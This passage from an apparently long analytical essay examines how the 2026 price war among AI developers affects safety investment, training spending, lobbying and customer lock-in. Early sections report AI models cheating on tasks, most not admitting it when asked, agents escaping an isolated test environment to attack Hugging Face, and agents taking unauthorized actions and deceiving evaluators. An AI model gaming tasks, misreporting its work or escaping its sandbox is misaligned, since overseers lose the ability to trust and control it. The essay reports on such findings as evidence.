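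The results also fit poorly with the idea that higher profits lead to better-behaved models. OpenAI, whose losses are about as large as its revenue, had the lowest cheating rate, while a model from Google, whose parent company makes enormous profits, had the highest. Rates can also differ more between models from one developer than between models from two different developers. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated almost eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon. Flash is Google's name for its faster, cheaper models, so customers who choose a cheaper model from the same developer can end up with a less reliable agent.

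However, a cheaper model can behave better. Anthropic charged 20% less per token for Opus 5.5 than for Opus 5, and the cheating rate fell from 14.1% to 4.1%.

A small shift in usage can undo a gain of this size. If a share s of all agent runs moves from a model with cheating rate r₁ to one with rate r₂, the average rate rises by

s × (r₂ − r₁)

If everyone who used Opus 5 upgraded to Opus 5.5, and a quarter of their work then moved to the worst of the open-weight models, at 44.1%, the average across all their work would rise from 4.1% to 14.1%, the same as when they used Opus 5.

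These percentages are rough. The margin of error puts Opus 5.5 between 1.2 and 7.8%, so the test barely separates it from Gemini 4 Neon, though it clearly separates both from Grok. Gray Swan funds its own public tests and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it sells private evaluations to AI developers. One of its founders, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in 2024.

Other tests put the models in a different order, so no single figure can rank developers by how careful they are. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting hidden instructions in the material an agent reads, while such attacks succeeded against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL in 94.3% of cases. A single attack got past safeguards against help with biological weapons 2.9% of the time for GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% of the time for Gemini 4 Neon.

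Low cheating rates matter mainly because they might predict how a model will behave when more is at stake. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the concern that a model that cheats on ordinary tasks will behave worse in those situations. Faisal cites research by Anthropic in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved more seriously.

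The leading developers also had bad results in 2026, so a customer who stays with OpenAI is choosing a developer with good recent scores but not a clean record. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute found that all five frontier models it tested had cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Also in July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face. In August, another British evaluation found that agents running on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had taken unauthorized actions online (Stokel-Walker, *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*).

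### Whether leading developers can keep users by cutting prices

If careful developers match their rivals' prices, customers have less reason to leave. Airbnb's workload illustrates how much the 2026 price cuts could matter. Suppose each of its 80,000 daily exchanges uses 5,000 tokens of input and 500 of output. They would cost about $6,000 a day on Claude Fable 5.1 and about $60 on GPT-6 Luna at its September prices. Switching from Luna to a free model could therefore save Airbnb very little for a company of its size, especially since it would have to pay for the servers to run the free model.

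Open-weight models can also be more expensive than they look. In NIST's 2025 tests, an American model cost 35% less, on average, than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance.

But some customers want a model's weights so that they can adapt it to their own data or keep using it whatever its developer decides, and a cheaper closed model does not provide them. American developers offer these customers less choice. Bot Mutiny, citing the House report, says that the best American open-weight model ranked tenth in a recent independent comparison, behind six Chinese ones. Price cuts on closed models are therefore likely to keep customers who want cheap answers, but to do less to keep those who want control over the model.

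Cutting the price to keep users also lowers the developer's margin. In the worked example, gross profit halves whether the developer cuts the price and sells the same amount or holds the price and loses half its customers. It has the same amount for safety research in both cases, but after the price cut its safeguards cover twice as much usage. Someone worried about users moving to careless developers should therefore prefer the price cut, unless the lost customers would have gone to an equally careful rival.

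### When companies that build on a model invest in its safety

Businesses such as Airbnb rarely give customers a model exactly as its developer made it. They can train it further, restrict what it does and check its answers. The economist Tsoy models how much of this work is profitable when one AI provider sells access to several competing companies. In one example, travel agencies use the same model in their chatbots. If a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about canceling a booking, the agency may face a fine or damage to its reputation.

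The model has four steps:

1. The provider decides how much to invest in safety. This helps every agency.
2. Each agency bargains with the provider over the price of access.
3. Each agency decides how much to add with its own safety training, which helps only that agency.
4. The agencies compete for customers.

An agency's cost for each unit it sells is

a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

where k is the agency's own safety investment and n is the provider's. The quantity a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b is the extra cost of safety failures, ρ describes how well the provider's work carries over to the agency's tasks, and β describes how quickly failures decline with more training. An agency adds its own training until the total, k + n^ρ, reaches the level at which more would cost more than it saves. If the provider has already reached that level, the agency adds nothing.

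An agency with fewer costly failures can take customers from its rivals. Part of its gain is therefore their loss, so each agency invests more in safety than would maximize the group's combined profit. With five agencies whose services are moderately similar (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and β equal to 1, each aims for a safety level 53% higher than the one that would maximize combined profit.

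But adding competitors does not always improve safety. With the same settings, going from two agencies to five lowers each one's target by 17%, because each spreads the cost of training over fewer customers. Tsoy also finds that competition reduces profits and therefore the ability to invest.

The provider has a weaker incentive because it pays for safety work whose benefits it shares. If it has half the bargaining power and charges a flat subscription, it recovers half of what its work is worth to the agencies. With ρ at 0.5, it does about a quarter of the safety work that would maximize everyone's combined profit. As long as the agencies are also investing, they make up the shortfall in safety, but each repeats work that the provider could have done once for all of them.

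In the model, a cheaper rival or a free open-weight model gives the agencies a better alternative, so they can bargain for a lower price. In Tsoy's extensions, the lower price alone does not change how much anyone invests in safety, because an extra unit of safety work is still worth as much. The exception is a provider whose fees fall so low that it leaves the market.

Total safety can fall if the agencies switch to the open-weight model, because they then have to do all the additional safety work themselves. Agencies that were already investing in safety when they used the closed model bring the new one up to the same level, but those that relied entirely on the provider's work may settle for less.

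All of this concerns everyday errors, such as toxic answers and bad advice, which become less frequent as developers collect more training data. Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. The agencies invest because failures cost them money, so in the model they have no reason to prevent a disaster that harms only other people.

### What hosts and business buyers add in practice

The House inquiry offers some evidence that buyers take precautions. DoorDash authorized the models that its engineers deployed, and Airbnb runs Qwen on servers in the United States, which the chairmen agreed greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data to China. But running a model on American servers doesn't fix flaws in the model itself. The chairmen cite research in which some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive subjects.

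Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, doubts that buyers will pay for safety. He says in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) that companies focused on their costs will "ignore security and safety issues", as they always have. Tsoy's model suggests that this is too sweeping, since a company has good reason to prevent failures that drive away its own customers. Montgomery's claim is more plausible when the failures harm someone else.

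Buyers also need to know which model a product uses and how safe that model is. Anysphere sold Composer 2 under its own name, and the public learned that it was built on a Moonshot model only after an independent programmer recognized it. Until then, customers who wanted to avoid Moonshot for safety reasons would not have known to avoid Composer 2. Public comparisons such as Gray Swan's tracker may help. According to InternetUA, one of the tracker's purposes is to help businesses judge the risks of particular models. Faisal reports that Kolter told TechCrunch buyers want to know "there is reasonable alignment in there by default".

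Companies that host open models for paying customers can screen requests and cut off people who misuse the service. But these hosts all sell the same models, so if checks add 5% to the cost of serving, as in the earlier example, a host that skips them can charge less for identical answers. Hosts also can't screen requests to a model that someone runs on a private machine.

### Why misuse depends little on market share

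A careless AI agent causes more accidents as more people use it. Deliberate misuse depends less on how many people use a model, because people planning an attack can look for whichever sufficiently capable model has the weakest safeguards.

Suppose a million people use AI and 100 of them want to attack someone with it. Eighty of the 100 seek out a capable model with weak safeguards, and the other 20 use whatever the people around them use. If a price war then moves half of all ordinary users to the model with weak safeguards, about 10 of those 20 attackers move with them. That model's share of users rises from almost nothing to half, but the number of attackers using it rises only from 80 to about 90.

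A few attackers can do a lot of harm. In late September and early October 2026, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks within days. According to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. Airbnb's choice between Qwen and Claude for answering its guests would not have affected these break-ins.

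Market share could still matter indirectly if customers funded the next weakly protected model, but so far many have not. Airbnb and DoorDash told investigators they had paid Chinese developers nothing, and the chairmen report that leading Chinese developers are sustaining heavy losses with help from state funds and subsidized computing power. Developers with that support could keep releasing models even if every American company stopped using them.

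Some new Chinese licenses require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, which could turn free users into a source of income. The USCC also argues that wide adoption helps Chinese developers improve their models even when it earns them no money. Both effects would strengthen the models available to attackers gradually, whereas a single release can do so in a day. Zhipu released its model for anyone to download about five months after Anthropic restricted Mythos.

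## Whether cheaper models slow investment in stronger ones

The harm people can do with AI depends on how capable the available models are, and therefore on how quickly developers build stronger ones. Ball and Lambert both expect thin margins to slow that development, because a developer that earns less from each new model has less reason to pay for the next. Spending on AI nevertheless kept rising in 2026 while prices fell, though companies had planned much of it before the price war began.

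### When a training run pays for itself

A developer has to recover the cost of training a model from the gross profit the model earns before rivals match it. In the earlier example, training costs 150 and the model earns 60 a month for six months. A price war might cut the monthly profit to 30, and faster imitation might cut the six months to three.

| Monthly gross profit | Months until rivals catch up | Total gross profit | Left after training cost of 150 |
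|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 6 | 360 | 210 |
| 30 | 6 | 180 | 30 |
| 60 | 3 | 180 | 30 |
| 30 | 3 | 90 | −60 |

Either change alone leaves a small profit, but both together cut the total to a quarter, and the developer would do better not to train the model. Strong open-weight models can reduce both the monthly profit and the time before rivals catch up, which is why Ball and Lambert expect them to have such a large effect.

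A developer in the last row could also train a smaller model. If a run costing 80 produced a model that still earned 30 a month for three months, the developer would make a profit of 10.

Long computing contracts can also give a developer reason to finish a training run it would otherwise cancel. Suppose 100 of the 150 goes to chips that the developer has already rented, cannot return and does not need for customers. Canceling the run then saves only 50, while finishing it brings in 90. Anthropic's October prospectus lists more than $530 billion in spending on computing services and leases over the next eight to ten years, including about $115 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $45 billion with Microsoft. Mowshowitz puts the company's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion and expects it to need more.

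The final training run may also be cheap compared with what a successful model earns. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in December that the company had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40% of that speed and a rent of $3 per chip per hour, 10²⁶ operations would cost roughly $200 million. *The moat is moot* (Nicolas, 2026) cites estimates that Anthropic keeps 65 to 85% of its revenue after serving costs. Even 65% implies an average gross profit of $2.4 billion a month in the first nine months of 2026. A model that earned a tenth of that would cover the cost of its final run in less than a month.

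This calculation leaves out the experiments, failed attempts and salaries behind each model, which together cost far more than the final run. A reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, also points out that the largest models may have needed more than 10²⁶ operations. Still, the calculation suggests that a price war is unlikely to make a leading developer cancel an individual run. If thin margins slow investment, they will probably do so by shrinking the whole research program.

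### Escaping price competition by being better

The table leaves out what the developer would earn without the new model. Suppose its current model earns 40 a month and a better one would earn 60. Over six months, the upgrade adds 120, so a training run costing 150 isn't worthwhile. Then an open-weight model catches up with the current model and cuts the current model's profit to 5 a month, while a better model could still earn 45. The developer now earns less whether or not it upgrades, but the upgrade adds 240 over six months, so the training run is worthwhile.

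Price competition can therefore encourage investment if it reduces the profit from old models more than the profit from new ones. In the LessWrong model described earlier, a stronger open rival cuts both profits by the same amount, so the incentive to upgrade stays the same until the rival overtakes the current model. Prices in 2026 look more like the new example, since developers cut the prices of their small models by 80% or more but left the list prices of their best models unchanged.

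Nicolas argues that the leading developers keep escaping competition from cheaper models in this way. Open models take about four months to catch up with the best closed ones, but Anthropic and OpenAI typically release something new every eight weeks. On OpenRouter, closed models cost 4.3 times as much per token as open ones in January 2026 and 6.2 times as much in October. Nicolas takes this as a sign that customers still pay more for the most advanced models.

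The ratio is misleading, however, because it rose only as a result of open models becoming cheaper even faster than closed ones. In dollars, the price gap shrank from 93 cents per million tokens to 44 cents, and closed models' share of paid tokens fell from 68% to about 30%. Developers pay for training in dollars, so on OpenRouter closed developers only partly escaped competition from cheaper models. They did better among large customers. Nicolas reports that Anthropic and OpenAI receive 86% of corporate spending on AI, up from 67% a year earlier.

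A developer can escape price competition only while it keeps improving its models. If it pauses, imitators catch up and push its prices down towards the cost of running the models. Price competition may then leave it with less money but just as much reason to hurry.

### Demand that grows as prices fall

Lower prices also attract more usage. When a resource becomes cheaper to use, total consumption sometimes rises, an effect known as the Jevons paradox. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, predicted this for AI after DeepSeek's breakthrough in January 2025. *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier* (Mills, 2026) reports that Citadel Securities found the same pattern in September 2026: cheaper tokens were increasing usage, and total spending on AI was rising.

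Developers do not always make more profit when customers spend more. If the 30% price cut in the worked example raises sales from 100 units to 170, customers spend 19% more, but developers have to supply 70% more units.

| | Before the cut | After the cut | After the cut, serving cost also 30% lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units sold | 100 | 170 | 170 |
| Customers' spending | 100 | 119 | 119 |
| Gross profit | 60 | 51 | 71 |

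In the middle column, customers spend 19% more and the developer needs 70% more computing power to serve them. The companies that sell and rent out chips gain, but the developer's gross profit falls by 15%. The developer and the chip companies can all gain if serving costs fall as fast as prices.

Real developers had mixed results. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter of 2026, to $16.8 billion, after growing by about 147% the quarter before, according to Patience. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier, though OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. Some of the new demand went to other companies. Usage of DeepSeek's new V4.1 Flash model on OpenRouter rose by 172% in the week of the September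 price cuts, Mills reports.

Computing power was scarce even before the price war. The cost of renting AI chips rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) estimated that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. While computing power is this scarce, a cloud company can keep building data centers profitably even if the developers that rent them earn little.

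### Investors and companies with other reasons to spend

Investors who are betting on the prize, as developers do in Gan's model, do not need each AI system to earn back its cost through sales. A training run that costs 60 more than it earns in sales is a good bet if it adds two percentage points to the chance of winning a prize worth 4,000, because the added chance is worth 80. A price war discourages these investors only if it makes them expect a smaller prize or doubt that the company can win it.

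Their behavior in January 2025 fits this description. In the week that DeepSeek's cheap R1 model caused AI stocks to fall sharply, the Japanese investment company SoftBank was reportedly seeking to invest up to $25 billion in OpenAI at a valuation of nearly $300 billion, almost double its valuation a few months earlier. The Obsolete Newsletter, which covers AI and capitalism, called the two reactions contradictory because companies that sell only AI cannot be worth that much if AI becomes a commodity. The plan makes more sense if SoftBank was paying for a chance at something larger than the market for today's models.

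Other companies gain from cheap models because they sell products used alongside those models. Nvidia, for example, sells chips, which every model needs. A free model that attracts new users can increase Nvidia's sales, so the company has a reason to release its own open-weight models and to oppose restrictions on such models. However, the Obsolete Newsletter notes that lower AI prices could reduce Nvidia's very high profit on each chip, even if it sells more of them.

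In October 2026 Meta released Muse Wonder, a closed frontier model, and three days later published the weights of Muse Spark Open, which it called the most capable American open-weight model. Patience observes that Meta, which sells advertising, makes no money directly from either. Meta has no cloud business or sales force to sell Muse Wonder to companies, and many potential buyers will find the free model good enough.

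Meta can still benefit if better AI keeps people on Instagram for longer or helps advertisers reach them. Outside estimates cited by Epoch AI suggest that in mid-2025 about half of Meta's AI computing power ran the systems that choose posts and advertisements. The chips running those systems would keep earning money even if the market for AI models became unprofitable.

Companies like these can weaken OpenAI's and Anthropic's profits while continuing to invest themselves. Investment would then slow mainly at developers that depend on selling models for their income. This might change which company reaches the next level of capability first, but have little effect on when that happens.

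### Spending after DeepSeek and during the price war

On January 27, 2025, Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then. A week earlier, DeepSeek had released R1, which rivaled OpenAI's o1 model on important tests at about a twenty-seventh of the price. Many investors concluded that developers would need far fewer chips than expected.

Within weeks of the panic, Nvidia's shares were down only 1% for the month, and the large technology companies were still planning big increases in spending, according to The Obsolete Newsletter. The newsletter also cited a SemiAnalysis report that the cost of renting an H100 had risen sharply after DeepSeek released its previous model in December.

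Spending then rose. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent about $410 billion on capital investments in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). In May 2026, before the price war, Epoch AI reported that the big cloud companies' capital spending was growing by about 70% a year and that the companies expected similar growth in 2026. By October, the four companies planned to spend up to $740 billion for the year, 80% more than in 2025. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) lists about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta.

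These figures rule out a sudden collapse in investment. They are weaker evidence against a gradual slowdown, because data centers take years to plan and build, and the companies had committed much of the 2026 money before prices fell in June. The companies also pay for the data centers largely with profits from advertising, online retail and ordinary cloud services. Ball's claim that open models discourage further spending could also be true even while total spending rises, if it would have risen faster without them.

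Developers' own spending is a better test, since their margins are the ones that shrank. Josh You (2026) finds in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending was tripling each year.

The third-quarter figure is about 75% more than Anthropic spent in the second quarter. Computing costs had fallen from 160% of the company's revenue in 2025 to 48% in the first half of 2026, but rose to almost 60% in the third quarter. As competition intensified, Anthropic spent a larger share of its revenue on computing power and paid extra to get it through short-term contracts. Some of that power served customers and wasn't an investment in stronger models, but the increase makes it unlikely that Anthropic was cutting back.

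### Why growth in computing capacity slowed

One statistic seems to support the idea that cheaper models slow investment in stronger ones. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which is still very fast but down from roughly sixfold in 2023.

Shrinking margins are unlikely to have caused the slowdown, because growth slowed in 2024, before R1 and about two years before the price cuts of 2026. Epoch AI's explanation is that 2023 was unusual. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had set off a rush for computing power just as Nvidia's new H100 became available, and Nvidia's AI sales more than quadrupled in a year. Sales then grew about 70% a year. Chips have historically delivered about 30% more computing power per dollar each year, so a 70% rise in spending buys about 2.2 times as much computing power as the year before (1.7 × 1.3), which is close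 to the observed growth rate.

Growth appears to have slowed further after 2024, but the slowdown is not statistically significant. It may reflect a gap between generations of chips, because Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips by July 2026. Chip rental prices also rose by 30%, which is hard to reconcile with weak demand. If developers had bought fewer chips because they were earning less, rental prices should have fallen.

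Raw computing power also understates what the new chips can do. Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, includes memory and how quickly chips communicate, which both matter for running AI agents. On that measure, capacity grew 4.6-fold, compared with 2.6-fold for computing power alone.

Margins could matter more in a few years. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used only 15 to 20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025, so they can grow for a while by taking a larger share. If they started at 20% and quadrupled their computing power each year while the world total tripled, they would have about 80% within five years. To keep quadrupling after that, they would need world spending on AI chips and data centers to more than double every year. That spending was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world economy, and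 took up most of the big cloud companies' operating profits.

Once advertising and retail profits can no longer cover AI spending, the money has to come from AI customers or lenders, and both sources depend on margins. Lenders can react quickly. In mid-October 2026, after bad inflation figures, the annual cost of insuring the debt of CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, rose in one day from about 6% of the amount insured to more than 10%. Two data center listings fell through around the same time. Patience attributes this to rising interest rates rather than the price war, and notes that lenders were still willing to finance projects with a creditworthy customer. If a price war made OpenAI or Anthropic look less creditworthy, companies building data centers for them would find it harder to borrow.

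### Whether less spending would slow progress

Even if thin margins reduced spending, capabilities might keep improving at almost the same rate. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) argues that most of the recent growth in capabilities has come from better algorithms rather than larger training runs. Kaplan has seen training data at Anthropic that outsiders have not.

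Some of the comparisons in his article support this. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training. But they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The improvement came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model practices tasks and learns from its successes. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did better than its o3 in pretraining, yet o3 scored 149 and GPT-4.5 only 137. Reinforcement learning also uses computing power, so these cases mainly show that developers can build a stronger model without a bigger pretraining run.

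Outside evidence supports this. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capability index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before, even though growth in new computing capacity had slowed by then. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's models have improved at predicting text about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Progress on other measures of capability sped up much less, and researchers disagree about why.

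Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested where such gains come from. They trained small models using combinations of public datasets and training methods from each year between 2019 and 2025. Over that period, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their largest runs used only 10¹⁹ operations, a ten-millionth of Anthropic's figure, so the split may be different at the frontier.

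Algorithmic progress still requires spending on computing power, however, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments. Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Some discoveries are also useful only in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which a method makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient but a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. A developer that stopped enlarging its training runs would miss some of these gains.

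Suppose that each year a developer uses 2.5 times as much computing power for training, and better algorithms make each unit six times as productive. Its effective computing power then grows 15-fold a year, or by 3.9 doublings.

| Change | Growth from computing power | Growth from algorithms | Doublings a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5× | 6× | 3.9 |
| Training runs stop growing | None | 6× | 2.6 |
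| Training runs stop growing and algorithms advance half as fast | None | 2.4× | 1.3 |

On these assumptions, ending all growth in training runs would slow progress by only a third. Also cutting experiments, so that algorithms advanced half as fast, would slow it by two-thirds. A price war is therefore more likely to delay dangerous capabilities if it reduces spending on research than if it only leads developers to do smaller training runs.

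Developers short of money may also change how they do research. A price war gives Anthropic more reason to automate its research. On Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the company already considers this necessary to keep up with its rivals. Better algorithms lower the cost of training and serving a model, and OpenAI had already used one of its models to find some of the savings behind its July price cuts. McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI takes over more of the work on algorithms, even if training runs hardly grow.

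That could defeat the purpose of the brake. People who welcome thin margins hope for more time before AI becomes too capable to control, and AI that improves its own successors is one of the most likely ways to lose that time. Kaplan writes that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight", which requires people to check the research as AI does more of it. These checks slow the research, so a developer relying on automation to keep up with cheaper rivals has a reason to do fewer of them.

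## Whether lower profits limit the power of the leading AI companies

Lambert welcomes thin margins partly because he expects them to leave power less concentrated. But not all of the leading AI companies' power comes from profit. They can spend money on politics and on buying other companies, but they also decide who may use their models and on what terms, and they own or rent enormous amounts of computing power. One of them may also have a more capable system than any other company. Falling profits directly reduce only the money they can spend, and political influence costs them very little compared with their other expenses.

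### Money for politics and acquisitions

OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying the US federal government in the third quarter of 2026, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. That is less than 0.03% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue for the quarter. Meta spent another $5.9 million, the most of any big technology company, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026).

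The price war did not stop lobbying spending from growing. The total for OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia was 61% higher than a year earlier. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI nearly doubled its lobbying budget to $2.22 million, although it was losing billions of dollars, and Anthropic nearly tripled its own to $3.53 million, according to digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a *Financial Times* report.

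Elections cost more, and much of the AI industry's election money goes through super PACs, American political groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums but cannot give money to candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to a count cited in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) gives a much higher figure, more than $180 million, but it counts what AI companies and a few wealthy people gave to political groups rather than what the groups spent on candidates.

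The largest network, Leading the Future, supports light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. These donations came from personal fortunes, so OpenAI's losses did not prevent them. A price war might reduce such gifts if it made the donors' shares much less valuable.

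Leading the Future's spending achieved little in the November elections. Its largest effort in a competitive race was in South Carolina, where two super PACs linked to it spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that the network began with about $100 million and still had just over $20 million after the election. More money would probably not have helped much, since the network did not spend all it had.

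*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found in late October that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Campaign finance experts told Sledge that the groups had noticed how unpopular AI was. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) also links the industry's defeats to anger about data centers. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

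However, the election was a poor test of what the money can do. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and many of the losing candidates were Republicans who might have lost anyway. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #85*, consider it unclear how strongly AI affected the results for Congress. A large fund can also influence politicians who fear becoming its next target, even if it never spends the money.

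The industry was also divided. Public First, a rival network with support from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. In a Democratic primary in New York, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written a state AI safety law. Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost to an opponent who had also campaigned on AI safety.

*The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) divides $72.3 million of election spending into $44.4 million from groups that want stricter rules or oppose the industry's influence and $27.9 million from groups that favor light regulation. Some of the first group's money came from trade unions and Democratic donors. These figures contradict Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a group that campaigns for AI safety and told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

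Thin margins could therefore also reduce funding for campaigns for regulation. Anthropic gave $40 million to a nonprofit in the Public First network, on the condition that the nonprofit not spend it on elections. That is about 0.2% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, so the company could easily keep giving. But if a severe price war forced it to stop, Andreessen and Horowitz could continue their own donations.

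Profits matter more for acquisitions, which take far more money. A developer can pay with its own shares, but when investors expect lower profits, it has to give up a larger stake to buy the same startup. However, a price war usually lowers the startup's price too. Companies whose income does not depend on selling AI models gain the most, because they still have money to spend when other AI companies are up for sale.

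### Control over access and customer lock-in

A developer can refuse to serve a customer however little it earns from each sale, but this power is weaker if the customer can switch to another provider. Carvalho imagines AI companies withdrawing their services from an entire country, as in a national strike, but notes that their market power depends on how easily rivals can catch up. When strong competitors cause a price war, customers become harder to threaten, except where they need work that only the newest model can do.

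Early access can also strengthen companies that are already powerful. The OECD policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* warns that developers could favor large companies in cloud computing, cybersecurity or finance by giving them the most capable models first. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview for safety reasons, but in doing so it also chose which organizations could use the model to find flaws in software.

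Low prices may give developers a reason to make customers more dependent on them. *Up the Stack*, a 2026 essay by Narayanan and Kapur, starts from an economic result called the Bertrand paradox. Suppose two developers sell identical models that cost 0.4 per unit to serve. If one charges 1, the other can charge 0.95 and take every customer. They keep undercutting each other until the price reaches 0.4, where neither earns anything towards training.

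Most industries avoid the paradox because their products differ or customers cannot easily switch. Narayanan and Kapur think AI models come unusually close to the theoretical case. The leading models perform similarly and cost similar amounts to build, customers anywhere can use them, and tools that connect to several developers' models make switching easy. Narayanan and Kapur expect prices to settle near serving costs once supply catches up with demand and progress in training slows.

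Selling more would hardly solve the problem. Estimates put the investment in AI infrastructure at $4 trillion to $8 trillion by the early 2030s. To recover that within five years at a 5% profit margin, the companies would need $16 trillion to $32 trillion of revenue a year. The higher figure is about a quarter of the world economy.

Narayanan and Kapur compared AI with six earlier industries that needed heavy investment, including railroads, telecommunications and airlines. The companies that built the infrastructure usually earned little in the long run, while their customers did well. By contrast, software companies that sell to businesses have had gross margins of 75% or more for decades, partly because it is hard for customers to leave. Narayanan and Kapur therefore expect AI developers to survive by becoming more like those software companies.

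Developers can make it harder for customers to switch suppliers in several ways. They can sell finished products, such as ChatGPT, instead of raw access to a model. They can send engineers to redesign a customer's workflows around their AI, or sell agents that act as "digital workers" in every team. Such an agent gradually learns how the business operates, and the customer may lose that knowledge if it changes supplier. Contracts that commit customers to spending a fixed amount also make switching harder, and employees may forget how to do the work without the product.

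This dependence lets a developer charge more than its rivals. Suppose a rival sells the same service at a cost price of c per month, and switching would cost the customer K once. If the customer plans T months ahead, its current developer can charge up to

p = c + K / T

before the customer has a reason to leave. If c is 100, K is 1,200 and T is 24, the developer can charge 150 and keep a gross margin of 33%, even though a rival charges only what it costs to serve. Doubling K to 2,400 raises the possible price to 200 and the margin to 50%.

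A customer in this position is also easier to control, because it cannot quickly leave when the developer changes its terms. A price war over simple access to models could therefore leave developers with more power over their customers than before.

There was little sign of strong lock-in in 2026. Many customers moved from Anthropic to OpenAI in September, and DoorDash could replace most of its Chinese models almost immediately. Narayanan and Kapur accept that the strategy might fail, because much of the data that would tie customers down sits in other companies' software and experienced buyers can insist on contracts that let them leave. They also think Google and Microsoft are better placed than OpenAI or Anthropic, because both already sell businesses the software their employees work in.

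Security concerns could make it harder for customers to switch AI suppliers. The OECD points out that as agents gain deeper access to a company's computers, buyers may prefer a single supplier that sells both the agent and the tools to protect it. This would make it easier for a developer to keep the customers it signed up first, whether or not it is careful about safety.

### Who gains when model prices fall

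Users are the first to benefit, through lower prices. The OECD's quality-adjusted price index for language models fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. But customers do not necessarily spend less in total, because agents use far more tokens per task than chatbots do.

The companies that supply computing power may lose nothing. If the developer in the worked example sells the same amount after the 30% price cut, it spends as much as before on serving customers, and the share of its revenue spent on chips, electricity and data centers rises from 40% to 57%.

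Those suppliers face much less competition than the developers. The OECD cites estimates that three companies had 74% of the world's cloud computing market in 2023 and that Nvidia had 90% of the market for the type of chip most used in AI. Goldstein and Salib agree that a company elsewhere in the supply chain could capture the gains from cheaper AI. Their examples are ASML, which makes the machines that print advanced chips, and TSMC, which manufactures the chips.

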